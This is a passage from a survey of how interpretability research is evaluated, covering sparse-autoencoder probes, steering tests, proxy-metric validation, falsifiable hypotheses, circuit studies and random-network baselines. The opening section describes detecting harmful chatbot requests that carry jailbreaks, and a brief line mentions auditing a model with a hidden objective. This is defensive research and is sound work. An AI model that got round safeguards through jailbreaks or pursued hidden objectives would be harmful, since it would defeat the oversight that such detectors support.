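Smith and colleagues chose a task they thought would suit sparse autoencoders: detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. Some requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to get around the model's safeguards, and the final test included jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The team expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to handle these new jailbreaks better, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

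An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples, and one using about 20 features fitted them but was clearly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Subhash and Josh, in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, likewise report that detectors built on sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simpler ones under difficult conditions, and they doubt that accurate reproduction of a model's activity is a good proxy for useful results.

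The features did help Smith and colleagues find a fault in their data. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections with slightly different formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and a detector could have relied on these differences. The team removed them before comparing the methods, which may have helped the linear probe. They thought that, with more time, they could have found the fault without an autoencoder.

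Sam Marks, who had worked on the audit of a model with a hidden objective, objected to the conclusion. He argued that even an autoencoder that captured every concept in a model perfectly might not produce better detectors, and that the experiment instead tested whether detectors handle new cases better when they use only a few concepts. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and exclude the irrelevant ones. A member of the team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that such a large gap still counts against the method. The experiment is good evidence against using sparse autoencoders for this kind of detection, but weaker evidence about whether they help people understand a model.

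Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later got a more favourable result in *Steering LLMs?*, where they replaced the automatic descriptions with labels written by people. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, and looked for features that were active on posts with one tag and on few others. When they steered Gemma 2 with the best matches, the features for several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but still lower than asking the model in words.

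Part of the improvement may come from easier concepts. Asking in words also worked better with the forum tags than with the old descriptions, and the LoRA score came from Wu and colleagues' concepts, not the new ones. But the gap between the two ways of steering also narrowed when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the answer included the concept, which easier concepts do not fully explain.

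Jørgensen and Hansen found that features that closely matched a human label mostly had the expected effect when turned up. They had also filtered for features with a strong effect on the model's output, but removing that filter made little difference. In *AxBench*, by contrast, choosing features for how well they detected a concept had not improved steering. The difference may be that Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on their list, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the clearest matches and drop the rest.

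### Validating a measure for one task

Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies as an open problem in mechanistic interpretability. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a remedy for explanations in general, called task-grounded objective evaluation. Researchers would treat a formal measure's usefulness for a specific task as a hypothesis, and use the measure as a proxy only after showing that it predicts how well people do that task. Until then, in their view, a score may be "mathematically precise but practically meaningless". Only 35% of the people in their survey used quantitative measures to check explanations.

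To apply the proposal, a company that sells explanation software to online retailers could score several explanation methods with a deletion test and measure how much revenue fraud analysts lose when using each one. If the analysts lose less revenue with the methods that score better, the company could use the deletion test to screen new versions for them. This amounts to studying one row of Doshi-Velez and Kim's table at a time.

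Concentrating on one task fits the evidence, since measures that worked for detection failed for steering, and the measures for counterfactuals behaved differently on each dataset. But a convincing validation is difficult. The correlation between score and performance has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant with eight methods, and 0.99 with three, the number in Kares and colleagues' study. Comparing existing methods also brings back the confounds of the early heatmap studies. The company would learn more by damaging one method's explanations by known amounts, as Baer and colleagues did. It should cover the range in which it plans to use the score, because a measure that separates good explanations from terrible ones may not detect small improvements.

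Explanations can also improve people's performance without being faithful to the model. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, even random highlighting improved people's accuracy, because it persuaded them to follow a model that was better at the task than they were. A formal measure validated on such a task might give high scores to persuasive explanations whether or not they are faithful. Researchers could help reveal this problem by including placebo explanations and reporting results separately for cases where the model is wrong.

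Validating a cheaper measure requires at least one experiment with the intended users, so it saves money only if the company then uses the measure many times. A bank choosing between two tools should test both with its loan officers. The cost of validation is easier to justify for a company tuning hundreds of versions of one tool. Moshkovitz and colleagues present the approach as a cheaper complement to tests with people.

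Another risk is that developers who rely heavily on deletion scores may choose a version that merely exploits the test. The original experiment did not include versions chosen this way, so its result may not apply to them. The company should therefore test the winning version on analysts again before relying on it.

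## What a claim of transparency must state

A company that has tested its explanations only with a deletion measure can report a good deletion score, but it can't claim that the explanations help fraud analysts. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim stated the general rule that the evaluation should match the claim. A paper about reliability that reported only accuracy would break the same rule. Researchers who claim that a method helps in a particular application should test it there, or at least on people doing a closely related task. They can rely on formal measures if they claim only to have found a better way to optimise a class of models under some definition of interpretability.

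### Four things to report

Doshi-Velez and Kim also asked researchers to describe their work under four common headings. A bank that wanted to give its loan officers the two IBM rules might fill them in like this:

| What to report | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| How the problem is incomplete | The model predicts missed payments, but the bank also wants to avoid kinds of discrimination it has not thought of |
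| The level of evaluation | Application-grounded: its own officers decide on past applications |
| Task factors | One decision at a time, two minutes each, by people who know lending but not statistics |
| Method factors | Raw features as the basic units, in six conditions grouped into two rules, with no probabilities |

Writing this down shows that the bank's planned experiment would measure the wrong thing. The bank is worried about unnoticed discrimination, but having officers decide on past applications would measure how well they avoid bad loans. Even if they did very well, the bank would not know whether the rules help anyone notice discrimination. To find out, it would need to plant a discriminatory rule and see who finds it.

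Common headings also help people find evidence from other fields where users face a similar task.

The headings leave out several things that later experiments have shown to matter, such as what the control group sees and whether the explanation is faithful. None of them covers what result would count against the claim, so the bank could fill in every row and still not have claimed anything.

### One sentence, three claims

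"Our model is interpretable" mentions no user, task or comparison, so no result could contradict it. The bank might mean any of the following:

| Kind of evaluation | Testable claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | When our officers have two minutes per application, seeing the rules as well as the prediction lowers their rate of wrong decisions from about 25% to 22% or less | An experiment precise enough to rule out a fall of three percentage points |
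| Human-grounded | Adults who have read the rules correctly predict at least 90% of the model's decisions on a set of new applicants, half of whom it gets wrong, and do at least 20 points better than adults who have only seen 20 past decisions | Accuracy clearly below 90%, or a lead clearly below 20 points |
| Functionally grounded | On ten public datasets, our algorithm finds rule sets that are as accurate on new cases as those from the best existing method, with fewer conditions | Less accurate rules, or an existing method that needs no more conditions |

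These claims can be true or false independently. Officers might predict the model's outputs perfectly and still accept its mistakes. The algorithm might find shorter rules that are harder to use because they introduce new concepts, which slowed people down more than extra lines did in the experiment with alien recipes.

The claim about loan officers is the most useful to the bank and the hardest to refute. Even if every decision were independent, the experiment would need about 3,100 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 25% to 22%. The two experiments with fraud analysts had at most 500 per condition.

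Turning a broad aim into a claim like these takes work. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics* (Valerie Chen, Jeffrey Li and colleagues, 2021) compares explanation methods to medical instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone without giving the doctor a general understanding of the patient's health. In the paper's example, a data scientist wants to "debug" a model that recognises objects in photographs. Discussion narrows this to a specific worry, that the model may report a tennis racket whenever a photograph contains a person. Researchers can't test whether an explanation "helps with debugging" in general, but they can test whether it reveals this fault and whether a simpler tool would have done so too.

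### Hypotheses that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field has relied too much on intuition. A striking picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is faithful to it. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to use such pictures to form hypotheses, then run experiments that could prove them wrong.

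One of their case studies concerns single neurons, the basic units of a network. Many researchers had looked for neurons that respond selectively to one kind of input. In 2017, a team found a neuron in a text-predicting network that tracked whether a passage was positive or negative. Others generated the image that activated a neuron most strongly and treated it as a picture of what the neuron detects. Such an image can be misleading. If a neuron responds to random static, the method may produce a plain grey square, which is roughly the average of all static but looks nothing like it.

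Even if researchers describe a neuron correctly, the network may not depend on it. They can test this by switching the neuron off, which is called ablation. In 2019, a team found that ablating the sentiment neuron had very little effect on how well the network detected sentiment. A 2018 study by Morcos and others suggested that selective neurons, which respond mainly to one class of input, were no more important than neurons with no clear preference. But when researchers ablated many neurons together, selectivity seemed mildly beneficial, and in language models, losing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than losing less selective ones.

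However, ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place, because it removes a neuron from a network that has already learned to work with that neuron. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty for selectivity. The penalty hardly reduced performance, and some networks performed better. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding networks. This conclusion goes a little too far, because an ordinary network may still use its selective neurons even if a different network can do without them.

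They then show how to improve a hypothesis on this subject in stages:

1. Selective neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function. No result could contradict this, because nobody has said what a foundation is.
2. If selectivity is important, networks should contain selective neurons. This could turn out false, but finding a few such neurons would prove little, since some may occur by chance.
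3. If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should reduce accuracy.
4. Ablating neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and the more selective the neurons, the larger the drop. If the network instead relies on a pattern spread over many neurons, removing that pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The last version is the best because it includes a rival explanation and the evidence that would favour it. But both of its experiments are ablations, so they have the limitation that Leavitt and Morcos themselves pointed out.

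*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to current methods and adds two more. Claims should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and on new kinds of input. They should also be predictive, so that researchers can use them to predict how the model will behave in untested cases.

Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron might represent "doctor", in which case the model is inferring gender from a profession. Or it might represent "male", in which case its role is no evidence of bias. The training data can't settle the question, but new sentences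 can:

| Sentence to translate | If the neuron represents "doctor" | If it represents "male" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor said he was tired | Active | Active |
| The doctor said she was tired | Active | Inactive |
| The nurse said he was tired | Inactive | Active |

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends testing any proposed mechanism by changing the data so that the mechanism still applies but the shortcuts that might be mistaken for it no longer work.

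Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods and found that none met all three standards. Attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives each word when processing another, failed all three. Sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility and were rated "maybe" on the other two. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but experiments on networks' internals give good reasons for concern.

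### Meanings that change with the data

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, a language model from Google. Some neurons seemed to have a clear meaning when the researchers read the sentences that activated them most in one dataset. In another dataset, the same neurons seemed to do something completely different. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) attributes this partly to looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron strongly.

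Labelling a neuron from only the sentences that activate it is risky. Suppose a neuron is active on 20 of 1,000 sentences, and all 20 are about loans. It looks like a loan neuron, but if 200 of the sentences are about loans, it was inactive on 180 of them. Perhaps it responds to percentage signs, in which case it would look like a rain neuron in a set of weather reports that give the chance of rain as a percentage.

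Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see specialisation where there is none. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's components, and the connections between them, that can reproduce most of a particular behaviour. The behaviour here was copying, in which the model saw a sequence of words, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and had to continue it.

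Researchers sorted words into four bands from rare to common and added a mixed set as a control. They ran three circuit searches per set in each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models built for research, and found 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands had different connections, and those for rare words were larger. A reader could easily have concluded from this that some connections specialise in rare words.

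Connections found with only one band also improved performance on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests did detect a difference in small networks trained to follow two different rules, but they could still have missed very small specialisations, or ones inside a single component.

The result also depended on what the researchers counted as part of the circuit. When they kept every outgoing connection of the chosen components, instead of only those the search had selected, accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points. Anyone who claims that a circuit reproduces a behaviour therefore has to state which connections they kept.

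### Several accounts of one behaviour

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would give the same account of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to". Searching for a circuit involves many choices, including how to switch off connections and how to measure success. Mahale took the options for seven such choices from published software and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers it mainly used.

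The most common statement, with 41.1% of the analyses, named the early layers. The next, with 28.5%, named the late layers. If $p_c$ is the share of analyses that give statement $c$, the chance that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is approximately

$$1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

If we consider only the layers, 47.9% of analyses named the early ones, 43.6% the late ones and 8.5% the middle ones. The chance that two analyses chosen at random disagree is then $1 - (0.479^2 + 0.436^2 + 0.085^2) \approx 0.57$.

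| What was compared | Pairs of analyses that disagreed |
|---|---|
| Layers and circuit size | 73.2% |
| Layers and circuit size, with the same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Layers only | 57.3% |
| Layers only, among circuits of the same size | 27.1% |

Much of the disagreement thus came from comparing circuits of different sizes. Random circuits of matching size disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the searches found something real. The study covered only one small model and one task, and some published settings may be worse than others. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit, and 52% of those that did used the same measure of success.

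The EU's AI Act requires documentation of "the general logic" of high-risk systems. With this requirement in mind, Mahale proposes that a company list the analyses a competent person could defend and report how many of them support its account. The most lenient threshold in the study was 80%, and the most common statement reached about half of that. The law doesn't require companies to name layers, so this failure may matter little legally, but the same check would work for other claims about a model's internals.

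The two circuit studies seem to conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that different circuits performed the same computation, whereas Mahale argues that they did not, because two circuits agreed about which examples they got right barely more often than chance would predict. This evidence for real differences is weaker than it looks, because two circuits that are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of examples even if their mistakes are unrelated, and unrelated mistakes do not prove that the circuits reach the right answers in different ways. The studies also differ in design, since Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input words and kept the search method fixed, while Mahale mostly changed the method.

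Sometimes a model's behaviour has more than one valid explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) reports many circuits in very small networks that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. Because many circuits can be enough to produce a behaviour, claiming that one of them is how the model does it is a much stronger claim than saying it is enough. Anyone who makes the stronger claim should show that they looked for alternatives.

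### Convincing results from untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed related to the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's internal measurements correlate with whether a sentence is positive, and a simple classifier trained on the model's activity can also predict this to some extent.

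A standard correction for multiple tests removes the correlations. A random network still carries some information about which words are in a sentence, and a word like "terrible" is strong evidence of a review's sentiment. The classifier's success may therefore show that this information is present without showing that the network has learned anything about sentiment. The paper calls this a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, and recommends reporting uncertainty and comparing results with those from a randomised network.

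*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for sparse autoencoders. The study used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and versions of them with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to judge which words activated each feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers replaced the words with noise, the scores fell almost to chance.

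The descriptions of features in the random networks may well have been correct, because those features tended to respond to one word or a few, and a description like "active on the word *bank*" is easy to get right. Features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, but the score did not reflect this. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score is not enough to prove that an autoencoder has found something the model learned, though they don't deny that autoencoders can do this.

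Korznikov and colleagues left the network alone and randomised part of the autoencoder instead:

| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A paper that reported only the 0.90 would sound impressive. The lead of 0.03 over a partly random autoencoder is much more informative.

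### What researchers do at present

The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gives some idea of how often papers meet such standards. Of the 617 conference papers from 2023 and 2024, 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve, and 11% ran a user study. The share with user studies was nearly 20% at two 2025 conferences, one on computer vision and one on language. Suh and colleagues, using a narrower search, found a share of only 0.7%. A 2023 review quoted by Moshkovitz and colleagues found that one paper in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

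Because the researchers checked only 25 of the language model's answers about these papers, their true rate of agreement with it could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for the small percentages. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for one paper in ten, about 10% of papers would appear to have run a user study even if none had. Such errors are much less likely to overturn the finding that most papers propose methods.

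The survey of 34 researchers and practitioners has wider margins of error. Fifteen of them (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, but even if the sample were random, the true share could be between about 29% and 61%. About 71% worked in academia, so they may not be typical of people who use explanations in business. Just over half had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Five assumed without checking that their explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

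Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist of five points for papers on explanation methods:

| Point | What a paper should have | Common failing |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A precise goal, based on who will use the explanation and for what | A circular or undefined goal |
| Falsifiable claims | A main claim that some experiment could refute | A claim treated as self-evident |
| Faithfulness | A test suited to the stated goal | A convincing picture in place of a test |
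| Application | A concrete use in the real world | A vague benefit such as "helps trust" |
| Evaluation in context | A test with the intended users in the real setting, or a measure already validated for that task | Only synthetic measures |

Moshkovitz and colleagues say that existing papers have met each of the five points, though perhaps none has met them all. Their checklist includes faithfulness and the possibility of refutation, which the four headings of 2017 lack. Its last point is stricter than Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that a paper claiming only a better algorithm needs no users. They avoid some of this conflict by aiming their criticism mainly at methods meant to be useful to someone, not at research that tries to understand networks for its own sake.

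### Methods first or foundations first

Some researchers would rather develop methods now and leave the foundations for later. One argument for this is that many existing methods are broken, so building a theory around them would waste time. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about the old ones. Another argument is that new methods can produce useful insights quickly, while foundational work may take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that good foundations would eventually save effort by helping researchers avoid dead ends.

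The argument about speed has some support. About three quarters of the practitioners said that explanations had helped them, and the Google DeepMind team used sparse autoencoders to find a fault in its data without an agreed definition of a feature. These results are good reasons to keep inventing methods, but they don't justify making untested claims about them. Stating in advance what result would refute a claim takes a paragraph, and a comparison with a randomised network usually takes little compute.
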